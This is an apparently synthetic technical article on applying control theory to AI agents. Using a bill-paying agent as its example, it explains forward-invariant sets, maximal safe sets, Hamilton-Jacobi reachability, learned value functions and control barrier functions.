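# Mathematical control theory for AI systems and safe operating limits

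## The control view of an AI agent and its operating limits

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering a changing system by repeatedly measuring it, comparing the measurement with a target, and adjusting the inputs. Engineers use it in autopilots, chemical plants and power grids, often to prove that a quantity such as temperature or airspeed will stay within stated bounds. Some AI researchers want similar proofs for AI agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly observe their environment and choose actions that change it. Testing can show that an agent behaved well in the cases somebody tried, while a proof would cover every case its assumptions allow. The value of the proof would therefore depend largely on those assumptions.

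### The feedback loop

Suppose a user lets an agent built on a large language model pay invoices from a bank account and edit files in a folder. The agent reads the inbox, the account and the folder, takes one action (paying, editing, deleting, asking the user a question or waiting), and then reads everything again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each action changes what the agent observes next.

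The *state* $s_t$ at step $t$ consists of the facts about the agent and its environment that matter for what happens next: here the sum paid out so far this month, the charges still to come, the open invoices, the contents of each file and whether a backup exists. Some of these facts are numbers. Others are *predicates*, yes-or-no facts such as "the user has confirmed this payee". The *dynamics* are the rule, certain or probabilistic, that gives the next state:

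$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is everything the agent does not choose, such as a slow bank transfer, a new email or a subscription that renews automatically. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*, written $\pi$, which control engineers call the controller. In this case the policy is the language model together with the program that feeds it text and executes its answers.

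The user now sets two limits: no more than €500 may leave the account in a month, and no file may lose its last copy. The states that break either limit form the *failure set*, which the system must never enter. The *specification* is the formal statement of acceptable behaviour, and it may require more than staying out of the failure set.

A set of states $S$ is *forward invariant* under a policy $\pi$ if a system that starts in $S$ never leaves it. In symbols, $f(s, \pi(s), w) \in S$ for every $s$ in $S$ and every $w$ that can occur. If $S$ also contains no failure state, then checking this condition for single steps is enough to show that a system starting in $S$ never fails, so there is no need to simulate many months of payments.

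The spending limit shows that a set can fail to be forward invariant when the agent does not control every change in the state. Let $p$ be the sum paid out this month, and let $S$ be the set $p \le 500$. The agent's policy is to make a payment of $x$ only if $p + x \le 500$. The user also has a €40 subscription that the provider collects on the 28th. By the 20th the agent has paid out €480, and every payment has passed the check. On the 28th the subscription brings the total to €520, which is outside $S$.

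The fix is to track $r$, the automatic charges still due this month, and use the set $p + r \le 500$. The agent now pays $x$ only if $p + x + r \le 500$. When the provider collects its €40, that amount moves from $r$ to $p$, so $p + r$ stays the same. At the start of each month, $p$ resets to zero and $r$ is set to that month's automatic charges, which must total at most €500. Since $r$ is never negative, $p$ never exceeds 500. This leaves the agent only €460 to spend on its own initiative, and the proof still assumes that the list of automatic charges is complete. The state with €480 spent and the subscription still due breaks no limit, but the agent can no longer prevent the failure from there. That state is outside the *maximal safe set*, which contains all states from which some policy can still avoid failure.

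### Limits on actions, states and sequences

Different kinds of limits need different enforcement mechanisms. "No single payment above €200" limits one action, and a program can enforce it by checking only the proposed payment. This rule does little to control total spending, since three payments of €190 each obey it and add up to €570. The monthly cap limits the state, so enforcing it requires knowing what the agent has already spent. "Never pay a new payee before the user has confirmed" limits the sequence of actions. A payment forbidden on Monday can be acceptable on Tuesday at the same balance if the user confirmed the payee in between.

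Engineers often turn a limit on sequences into a limit on states by adding memory to the state, in this case one predicate per payee that records whether the payee has been confirmed. The failure set then includes every state in which money has gone to a payee who was unconfirmed at the time. The added memory can make the state space very large, since twenty payees, each confirmed or not, give more than a million combinations.

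Requirements on an agent can also be divided into safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property $P$ is a *safety property* if every violation shows up after finitely many steps, meaning that if a run $\sigma$ is not in $P$, then there is some $i$ such that no continuation of the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ is in $P$. "Never overspend" is a safety property because once the total passes €500, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. $P$ is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies $P$. "Eventually pay the electricity bill" is a liveness property because on any given day the agent might still pay tomorrow.

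A requirement to pay a bill "eventually" becomes a safety property when it is given a deadline, provided the state includes the date. If the requirement is to pay by Friday, a monitor can detect a violation on Saturday. Without a deadline, a monitor can never detect one, because the agent could still pay later.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They note that proofs of the safety part use an invariance argument, like the one above for the spending cap. Most guarantees in this field cover only the safety part, so they can hold for a useless agent. But when the environment changes on its own, an agent can violate a safety property by doing nothing, for example by missing Friday's deadline. The programming newsletter Computer Things therefore overstates the case for such environments when it says that a system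 that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

### Origins

*Design for a Brain*, by the British psychiatrist Ashby (1952), contains an early general statement of the idea that survival means staying within bounds. Ashby uses the term "essential variables" for those, such as an animal's pulse rate and body temperature, that are closely related to survival and so linked that a marked change in one sooner or later changes the others. The animal survives if no essential variable goes outside given limits. Blood sugar, for instance, has to stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands make the liver release sugar before the level reaches the lower limit.

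Ashby calls a line of behaviour stable if it never leaves a chosen region, which is the same property as forward invariance. He insists that stability belongs to the whole system rather than to any part, and that two stable systems can become unstable when joined. The payment agent's spending, for example, was safe or unsafe only in combination with the subscription. Ashby's method for finding the essential variables transfers less well to AI agents. It starts animals of a species from many different states and observes which disturbances die out and which grow until the animal changes into something very different. Nobody can experiment on a user's finances that way, which is one reason why writing down the limits is itself a hard problem.

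The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing viability theory in 1976 to study systems under constraints they must never violate. Its central object, the viability kernel, is the maximal safe set.

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* gave the study of control in animals and machines its name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warns that if we use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for us to interfere, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An off switch does not solve this, because people also act on feedback, and without timely information they do not know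 when to press the switch. Wiener's evidence was modest, chiefly checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. But his argument requires only a wrong objective and a delay, not a clever machine, and both can occur with a payment agent.

Aviation routinely uses the same idea. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of combinations of airspeed and load factor (lift divided by weight, the "g" that passengers feel) within which it may fly. *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination on and inside the boundary. A companion rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 1964) sets the positive limit at 2.5 or more for large aircraft and the negative limit at −1.0 for speeds up to design cruising speed. It allows lower figures if design features prevent the aircraft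 from exceeding them in flight. Regulators will thus accept an enforced limit in place of some structural strength once they trust the mechanism that enforces it.

Many modern airliners have envelope protection, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes as designed to stop the pilot from exceeding the flight envelope "inadvertently or intentionally". The FAA issued *Special Conditions* for the Airbus A321neo XLR because it found its general rules inadequate for an electronic flight-control system with this protection. The software counterpart of envelope protection is a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable.

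A payment agent moves from event to event, so differential equations don't describe its behavior as they do an aircraft's motion. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began developing supervisory control for such event-driven systems in 1982. Their work was poorly received. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall an anonymous reviewer who declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

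In the survey of the theory by Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a system is the set $L$ of all event sequences that it can physically produce. Some events are controllable, which means that a supervisor can forbid them. The rest, collected in a set $\Sigma_u$, happen regardless; a machine breakdown is their example. Let $K$ be the set of sequences that the specification permits, and $\overline{K}$ the set of all their beginnings. A supervisor can enforce exactly $K$, if $K$ is not empty and contains all its own beginnings, when

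$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

The condition requires that, after any permitted beginning, every uncontrollable event that can happen leads to another permitted beginning. The rule "at most €500 a month" fails this test, since the provider can collect €40 after the agent has spent €480. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every specification contains a unique largest part that passes, though it may be empty. For the payment agent, that part is the rule $p + r \le 500$, found above by hand. The supervisor that enforces it forbids as little as possible. They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, one of which nobody can close. The computed supervisor keeps the animals apart, always leaves them a way back to their starting rooms, and needs only two internal states.

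The theory has faced two difficulties ever since. First, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Wonham and colleagues count nearly ten million joint states for ten machines with five states each. Second, supervisors rarely see every event. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the classical result that a supervisor seeing only some events can enforce a specification only if the specification is observable as well as controllable. A specification is observable if the events seen so far always determine whether a next event is still permitted. If the bank reports charges two days late, the cap may not be observable. There may then be no single least restrictive supervisor, and the designer has to choose which otherwise permitted behavior to block.

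### Perrier's case for control theory in alignment

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, has mostly not used control theory. The position paper *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that this is a mistake and identifies two gaps. First, much alignment work consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise or compare. Second, researchers have no shared account of where in an AI system each safety measure acts, or of how the measures interfere with one another.

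The proposed "alignment control stack" has ten layers. The lower four run from physical hardware to model architecture. The next three cover training, outward behaviour and the model's internal workings, and the upper three cover preferences and safety, interaction between several AI systems, and society. Each layer has its own state, measurements and means of control, and each should give the layer above a guarantee, such as a bound on the states it can reach.

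Perrier illustrates a link between two layers with a toy model. During training, the model's weights change as $w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t$, where $u_t$ is the chosen update and $\xi_t$ is random noise. A safety score, such as one for toxicity, is $y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$, a fixed linear combination of the weights plus noise. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, textbook methods give the update rule with the lowest expected cost.

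The mathematics is standard, but it does not apply to a real language model, because toxicity is not a weighted sum of the model's weights and no known vector $c$ would make it one. The toy model also does not enforce a limit. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a score that includes it will eventually cross any threshold, however low the expected cost. The paper's other sketch treats two AI systems as players in a game with coupled equations, which Perrier concedes may be intractable.

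Perrier answers the objection that modern models are too complex for control theory by arguing that robust and stochastic control exist for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. That is true where somebody can bound the approximation error, but the paper does not do so for any AI system, and it reports no experiments. It proposes a research programme that begins with finding tractable but faithful models of agent dynamics, the function $f$, on which the rest of the programme depends.

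### Why AI agents fit the theory badly

Part of $f$ is easy to model, such as how a payment changes the total paid out or whether a file has a backup. No known equation predicts how a supplier will react to an email, or whether an edit to a contract will hurt the user a year later. The guarantees of control theory are therefore strongest for limits on what can be tracked exactly, such as spending and backups.

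*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in physical control systems, describes the model as slow, random, fallible and restricted to discrete outputs. Du and Chan would keep it out of the fast control loop. The model would adjust goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Its delays can then be treated as ordinary signal delays and its failed calls as lost data packets. Its mistakes are treated as a disturbance $\delta$, the distance between the setting it chose and the ideal one, with a bound on the probability that $\delta$ is large. If the conventional controller tolerates small disturbances, the whole system has a weaker form of that controller's stability. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's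 central open problem.

The template is even weaker for the payment agent. The agent has no fast inner loop that already keeps everything stable. There is also no useful notion of a small error, because one wrong digit in an account number can send the whole sum to a stranger.

The policy itself is also hard to analyse. An engineer can usually write a conventional controller down as a formula, but a language model has billions of parameters. Its developer may replace it after a few months, and any proof about the old model's behaviour would not carry over to the new one. These are reasons to prefer guarantees that treat the policy as unknown and constrain its actions from outside.

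Finally, many of an agent's actions are irreversible. A thermostat can let the bath cool a little and then correct the error. But a settled transfer may never be recovered, and a file deleted without a backup is lost. The controller has to act before such an error occurs, while the system is in a state where the error is still avoidable.

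## Finding the states from which failure can still be avoided

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall, with no room to steer, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Stopping from speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, here $400/10 = 40$ metres. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 metres from the wall, it can no longer avoid crashing. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. A monitor that checks only for a collision will detect no problem during those two seconds.

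The payment agent was in the same position once it had spent €480 with the €40 subscription still due.

### The maximal safe set

With $F$ for the failure set, the maximal safe set is

$$\Omega^* = \{\, s_0 : \text{there is a policy } \pi \text{ such that } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

The car's state is its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$, and $\Omega^*$ is the set of states where $d \ge v^2/10$. $\Omega^*$ depends on the available actions as well as the limit. For example, if the payment agent could cancel the subscription, the state with €480 spent would be safe.

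Viability theory pairs this set, its viability kernel, with a "regulation map", which lists, for each state in the kernel, the actions that keep the system in the kernel. The kernel can be empty, in which case every course of action eventually breaks the limits. Viability theory also defines a smaller set, the invariance kernel, from which the system stays within the limits whatever anyone does. For a car with a working accelerator, the invariance kernel is empty because a driver could drive into the wall from any state.

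*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to agents built on language models. Its example is a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The failure set contains low balances rather than forbidden words, so a purchase that looks harmless can be unsafe because of the bills that follow it. The agent sees only text, and several actual balances may fit what it sees, so a cautious version of the definition requires all of them to be outside the failure set.

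### Computing the set backwards

When the number of states is finite, a simple procedure finds the maximal safe set. For example, the state of a toy car can be written $(d, v)$, where $d$ is its distance from the wall in whole cells and $v$ is its speed, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the agent lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car then moves at the new speed. The failure set contains all states with $d < 0$.

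In the first round, we look for states whose actions all lead into the failure set. From $(0,2)$, the car can slow to speed 1 at best, which still takes it one cell past the wall. From $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, it can slow only to speed 2, which also takes it past the wall. We add these three states to the failure set.

The second round repeats the search with the enlarged set. From $(2,3)$, braking leads to $(0,2)$, which was added in the first round, and the other actions lead through the wall, so $(2,3)$ is added too. The third round adds no states, because from $(3,3)$ the car can brake to $(1,2)$, then to $(0,1)$, and then stop at the wall. The procedure ends, and the remaining states are the maximal safe set.

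In symbols, the procedure starts with $D_0 = F$ and computes

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : f(s,a) \in D_k \text{ for every action } a \,\}$$

$D_k$ contains the states from which failure within $k$ steps is unavoidable. Each round before the last adds at least one state, so a finite system needs finitely many rounds. Every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, and a policy that always takes such an action never fails.

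### The safety value function

The procedure gives a yes or no for each state. A *safety value function* also measures how much room is left. It starts from a *margin* $m(s)$, a number that is negative in the failure set and non-negative elsewhere, such as the distance to the wall or the euros left under the cap. The value of a state is the smallest future margin under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible:

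$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 1} m(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The first action leads to a next state $s'$, and the smallest margin from then on is either the margin at $s'$ or something that comes later. This gives the recursion

$$V(s) = \max_a \min\{\, m(s'),\, V(s') \,\}$$

A state is in the maximal safe set if its own margin and its value are both non-negative. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses an equivalent form that includes the present margin in the value, $V(s) = \min\{m(s), \max_a V(s')\}$. For the toy car the two forms give the same numbers, because the car never moves away from the wall:

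| Speed | $d=0$ | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ | $d=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The four negative entries mark the states that the backward procedure added. The table also gives the best policy for avoiding failure: take the action with the largest $\min\{m(s'), V(s')\}$. At $(3,3)$ braking scores 0 and holding the speed scores −3, so the policy brakes. It also brakes at $(4,1)$, where there is no danger, because stopping keeps the car as far from the wall as possible. This policy would not get the car to a destination, so it is useful mainly as a fallback.

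For the payment agent, the margin is $500 - p$. The best policy for avoiding failure is to make no more payments, but the automatic charges $r$ still go out, so the value until the end of the month is $500 - p - r$. The state with €480 spent and €40 due has a value of −20.

### Why a sum of rewards is different

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent by trial and error, maximises a sum of rewards over time, so high rewards at some times can outweigh low ones at others. Suppose one plan keeps the account €100 within its limit for three days but takes it €10 over on the fourth, while another keeps it €5 within the limit on all four days. If the reward is the daily margin, the first plan scores higher, with a total of €290 against €20, even though it breaks the limit. The second has the higher minimum margin, at €5 against −€10. A designer can add a large penalty for failure,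 but the penalty must exceed whatever the agent could gain by failing, and the designer may not know how much that is.

The smallest-margin recursion has its own drawback, which is that it can have many solutions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count less, and each round of updates shrinks the error in the values by at least that factor. Such an update, called a contraction, has exactly one solution. The smallest-margin recursion is not a contraction. If no margin is below −1000, for instance, the constant function $V = -1000$ satisfies it, and a learning algorithm that starts there will never leave. On a finite system, starting with very high values and repeatedly applying the recursion leads down to the right answer, but a neural network that learns from its own estimates has no such guarantee.

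Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019, which much later work uses:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,m(s) + \gamma \min\{\, m(s),\, \max_a V(s') \,\}$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026) describes $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. The discounted equation has a single solution, which approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For any smaller $\gamma$, the solution can be wrong about safety. For example, if a system's margin is 10 until it fails and −10 forever after, and failure is certain in $n$ steps, the discounted value is $10 - 20\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is positive when failure is 69 or more steps away, so the state is classified as safe even though failure is unavoidable. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 moves this threshold to 693 steps but makes learning slower and less stable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted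 Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the exact reachable set.

### Disturbances and opponents

So far the agent's action alone has determined the next state. Now suppose the road may be wet, so the brakes can slow the car at anything between 4 and 5 m/s². In the worst case the car needs $400/8 = 50$ metres to stop. At 45 metres it is inside the maximal safe set for a dry road but outside the one for the worst case.

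The recursion handles this by adding a second player, who picks the disturbance $w$ that is worst for the agent. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write it for $K$ steps as

$$V(s,k) = \min\{\, m(s),\ \max_a \min_w V(f(s,a,w),\,k+1) \,\}, \qquad V(s,K) = m(s)$$

The agent chooses first, so the opponent can respond to its action. The same formula covers a gust of wind, a hostile pilot and an error in the model, as long as $w$ stays within known bounds.

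In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, and the method is known as *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. Let $\tau$ be the time remaining and let $f$ now give the rate at which the state changes. In the form that Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, use, the value satisfies

$$\max\{\, \partial_\tau V - H(s, \nabla V),\ V - m(s) \,\} = 0, \qquad V(0,s) = m(s)$$

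with $H(s,q) = \max_a \min_w q^\top f(s,a,w)$. Here $H$ is the fastest rate at which the agent can raise the value against the worst disturbance. At each point either the present margin is the smallest one, so that $V = m$, or the value changes with the remaining time at the rate $H$.

We can check this with the dry-road car, whose long-run value is $V = d - v^2/10$. If the agent brakes at rate $u$, then $V$ changes at the rate $-v + vu/5$. Full braking, $u = 5$, makes this rate zero, so the car keeps whatever room it has, while gentler braking uses some of it up.

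The states with $V \le 0$ form the "backward reachable tube", which *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes as the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the agent does. A car inside the tube may still avoid a crash if the road turns out to be dry.

### Chance, and why "never" is too much to ask

Worst-case analysis ignores how likely the worst case is. If only one road in a thousand is wet enough to halve the safety reserve, a designer may prefer to limit the probability of failure. Let $P_N(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of avoiding failure for the next $N$ steps. It is zero in the failure set. Elsewhere $P_0(s) = 1$ and

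$$P_N(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,P_{N-1}(s')\,]$$

With a risk budget of 1%, the safe set consists of the states where $P_N(s) \ge 0.99$. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that an agent that sees the whole state can do just as well choosing its actions without randomness or memory of earlier states. When the agent sees only part of the state, the calculation has to run over its beliefs about the rest. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) treats an exact answer as unlikely and looks for a lower bound on the probability.

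The recursion of Pandya and colleagues averages the margin over the next observation, so its value can be positive even when the probability of failure is high. If a purchase leads with equal odds to a future with €100 to spare or one that is €50 short, the average margin is €25, although half the futures fail. Such a value function can be a good warning signal, but a positive value does not guarantee that the probability of failure is below a chosen limit.

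When noise has no upper limit, no controller can guarantee safety for all time. Suppose a controller must keep a quantity between −1 and 1, and every step adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.2. The best any controller can do is return the quantity exactly to zero before the noise is added. The noise still exceeds 1 in size with a probability of about 5.7 in ten million per step, so the chance of at least one failure is about 44% over a million steps and above 99% over ten million. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore guarantee safety for all time only when the noise is bounded. For unbounded noise, they bound the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps.

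A set of states where safety is certain can be necessary even when a small risk of failure is acceptable. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems with known continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and random disturbances from a bounded set in which no part has zero probability. They prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a non-empty set that no possible disturbance can make the system leave, so even a 1% chance requires such a set. Their method finds one and then bounds the probability of reaching it without failing first.

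Suppose that each month there is at least a one in ten thousand chance that the payment agent receives an unlisted charge large enough to break the cap. The cap will then be broken eventually, whatever the agent does. The user can still ask for a low risk of this happening within a year.

### The cost of an exact answer

The standard numerical method lays a grid over the state space and updates a value in every cell. With 100 points per variable, a system with $n$ variables needs $100^n$ cells. The car, with two variables, needs 10,000. Six variables need a trillion cells, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and ten variables need $10^{20}$. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) put the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables.

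Better hardware and code have made small problems very fast to solve. Weekly and Bayen solved a standard three-variable problem, in which one aircraft evades another, in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card with 51 points per variable. Such calculations used to take minutes to hours, so engineers did them once and stored the result. A robot can now recompute its safe set as the wind or the road changes. Computing time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, though. Four variables at the same resolution take 0.22 seconds, and Weekly and Bayen say of this growth that "we only move the constants". They also warn that rounding can change whether cells in a thin band along the boundary are classified as safe, so a designer should treat that band as uncertain.

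If six variables fall into two groups of three that do not affect each other, the problem can be split in two, and two grids of a million cells each replace one grid of a trillion. The payment agent's spending and file backups can be separated this way, and waiting is a safe action for both as long as $p + r \le 500$. Splitting the problem fails when the action needed to avoid one failure causes another.

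### Learned value functions

Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network in *DeepReach* (2020). The network takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the discrepancy, so it doesn't need a set of correct values to learn from. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that how much memory and training the network needs then depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, rather than on the number of variables.

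The network gives the exact value function only if the discrepancy is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice. Errors in one direction make the agent too cautious, and errors in the other can classify states as safe when failure is unavoidable. DeepReach penalises both equally. Givens and colleagues tested it on the six-variable version of the two-aircraft problem, where the true answer is known. Its value function overstated safety at about half the states and classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

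The paper's own method, ConDR, biases errors towards caution. It keeps the learned value below the present margin by construction and builds a safety allowance $\epsilon$ into the equation that the network is trained to satisfy. The exact solution of this altered equation never exceeds the true value and lies at most $\epsilon\tau$ below it. On the six-variable problem, ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states.

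The effect on collisions was smaller. Givens and colleagues started the aircraft from states known to be safe and let the learned function override a pilot who flew straight ahead. Against a trained pursuer, 16% of flights ended in collision without the override, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. A correct value function would have prevented every collision. Even a small share of misclassified states can cause many collisions when an opponent steers towards them, or when the learned policy picks the wrong manoeuvre near the boundary.

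ConDR can also be certified after training. If the network violates the equation by at most $\delta$ everywhere, raising the threshold for "safe" from 0 to $\delta T$, where $T$ is the time horizon, excludes every truly unsafe state. But finitely many samples are not enough to verify this bound everywhere. From 200,000 random points, Givens and colleagues obtain a $\delta$ that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the sampled space, so the guarantee does not cover the remaining 1%.

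Summary scores can hide such gaps. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the discount factor by working backwards through time slices and blending each slice with the one already solved, which makes every slice a contraction. The paper compares this method with MPC-DeepReach, a 2025 variant by Feng, Qiu and Bansal that adds training labels from simulated runs. On a 40-variable benchmark, only 0.25% of the states that MPC-DeepReach predicted to be safe failed, against 3% for Contract2Reach. But MPC-DeepReach's boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72% of the two-dimensional cross-sections examined and was missing from 9%. For Contract2Reach, the figures were 27% and zero. The affected regions occupy so little of the 40-dimensional space that random samples almost never land in them.

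Feng and colleagues have handled the largest systems so far, learning value functions for up to 80 variables. On the 80-variable benchmark, their method wrongly classified about 2.1% of the failing states as successful. The correct answer is known for that benchmark because its structure is simple, with one leader and 79 followers. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work on 80 variables that all interact.

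Feng and colleagues ran a harder test on a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate within strict speed limits. The learned policy succeeded from 4.8% of random starting states, against 0.6% for MPC-DeepReach, and gravity made failure unavoidable from most of the others. They could certify 3.65% of the state space as safe for the learned policy, and none for the competing methods. A set is certified if, with near-total confidence, at most 1% of its states lead to failure. In another test, where two cars pass in a narrow street, they certified the whole region of interest, though 286 of 100,000 simulated runs from it still failed.

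Feng and colleagues also trained a value function for a racing car from an overhead image with more than 16,000 pixels. In 50 simulated trials on new tracks, a filter based on this function prevented every collision, while the unfiltered controller crashed in 48% of trials. A physical model car using the filter then drove ten laps of a new track without a collision, while the unfiltered version crashed three times in its first lap. The car's motion depends on only a few variables, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can handle rich observations than that it can handle complicated dynamics.

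Language-model agents also have rich observations, and Pandya and colleagues learn a safety value function for them directly from text, but training data is an obstacle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that learning a good value function takes many samples, which is a problem when the number of attempts is limited. A racing simulator can produce millions of crashes without real damage, but an agent that handles a user's money needs a simulator in which suppliers, banks and colleagues react realistically. Errors in that simulator cause errors in the learned safe set.

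## Barrier functions and other certificates of safety

To prove a system safe, it is enough to show that some forward invariant set contains the starting state and no failure state. This set can be smaller than the maximal safe set, which is hard to compute for large systems. A *certificate* is a mathematical object, usually a function of the state, that proves such a set exists and that anyone can check.

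Checking a certificate is usually easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two primes whose product is 8,051, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of the British research agency ARIA, Ammann wants to leave the search to AI and trust only a small checker, and plans to store certificates alongside the world models they certify. Checking can still take a lot of computation, because a safety certificate makes a claim about infinitely many states, and testing it at one state doesn't show that it holds at the others.

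### Lyapunov functions and stability

The oldest certificates in control theory concern stability. A pendulum with friction eventually hangs still, and we can prove this without calculating its path, because it keeps losing energy. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised this argument in 1892. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases whenever the system is away from the target.

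For example, let $z$ be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose the heating changes $z$ at the rate $\dot z = -z$, where the dot means "rate of change". Then $V = z^2$ changes at the rate $2z\dot z = -2z^2$, which is negative unless $z = 0$. The room therefore approaches its target temperature from any starting temperature.

Stability and safety are different properties. Suppose a boiler has a target of 80 °C and must never exceed 90 °C. It is stable but unsafe if it heats up to 95 °C before settling at 80 °C, and safe but not stable if it drifts between 60 °C and 85 °C forever. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) treats invariance as a safety property and stability as a liveness property, because a stable system eventually gets close to its target.

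A Lyapunov function can also prove safety, because a system that starts in the set $V \le c$ never leaves it. But this holds for every $c$, so the system can never move to a state with a higher $V$. With $V = (T-80)^2$, a boiler at 82 °C could never warm to 85 °C, although that temperature is harmless. Ames and colleagues therefore consider this approach too restrictive for safety.

### The barrier condition

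A barrier function $h$ defines the safe set as the states where $h(s) \ge 0$. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when $h$ is not falling at any point on the edge, where $h = 0$, provided the gradient of $h$ is nonzero there. This condition doesn't restrict behaviour inside the set, so an agent could approach the edge at high speed and then have to stop abruptly. The barrier certificates of the 2000s, in their simplest form, did not let $h$ fall anywhere, which would forbid all spending if $h$ were the money left in a budget.

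A *control barrier function* allows $h$ to fall, but more slowly near the edge. Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)u$, where $u$ is the agent's action, $f$ is the change that happens without it, and $g$ is the effect of the action. Then $h$ changes at the rate $\dot h(s,u) = \nabla h(s)^\top (f(s) + g(s)u)$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some action in the set $U$ of available actions satisfies

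$$\dot h(s,u) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such as $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for a positive number $\gamma$.

An agent that always picks such an action can never leave the safe set. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall, as Nagumo's theorem requires. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition also limits how fast the agent may approach the edge, since it implies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which never reaches zero. If the condition also holds outside the set, an agent that leaves through an error must move back, because $h$ is negative there and the right-hand side is positive. The proof requires the chosen action to vary smoothly enough with the state. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse for closed and bounded sets. If such a controller keeps the system inside, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some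 $\alpha$.

The agent's own policy $\pi$ knows nothing about $h$. A small optimisation problem changes its proposed action as little as possible:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - \pi(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,u) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

The constraint is linear in $u$ and the objective is quadratic, so this is a *quadratic program*. Computers can solve small ones many times a second.

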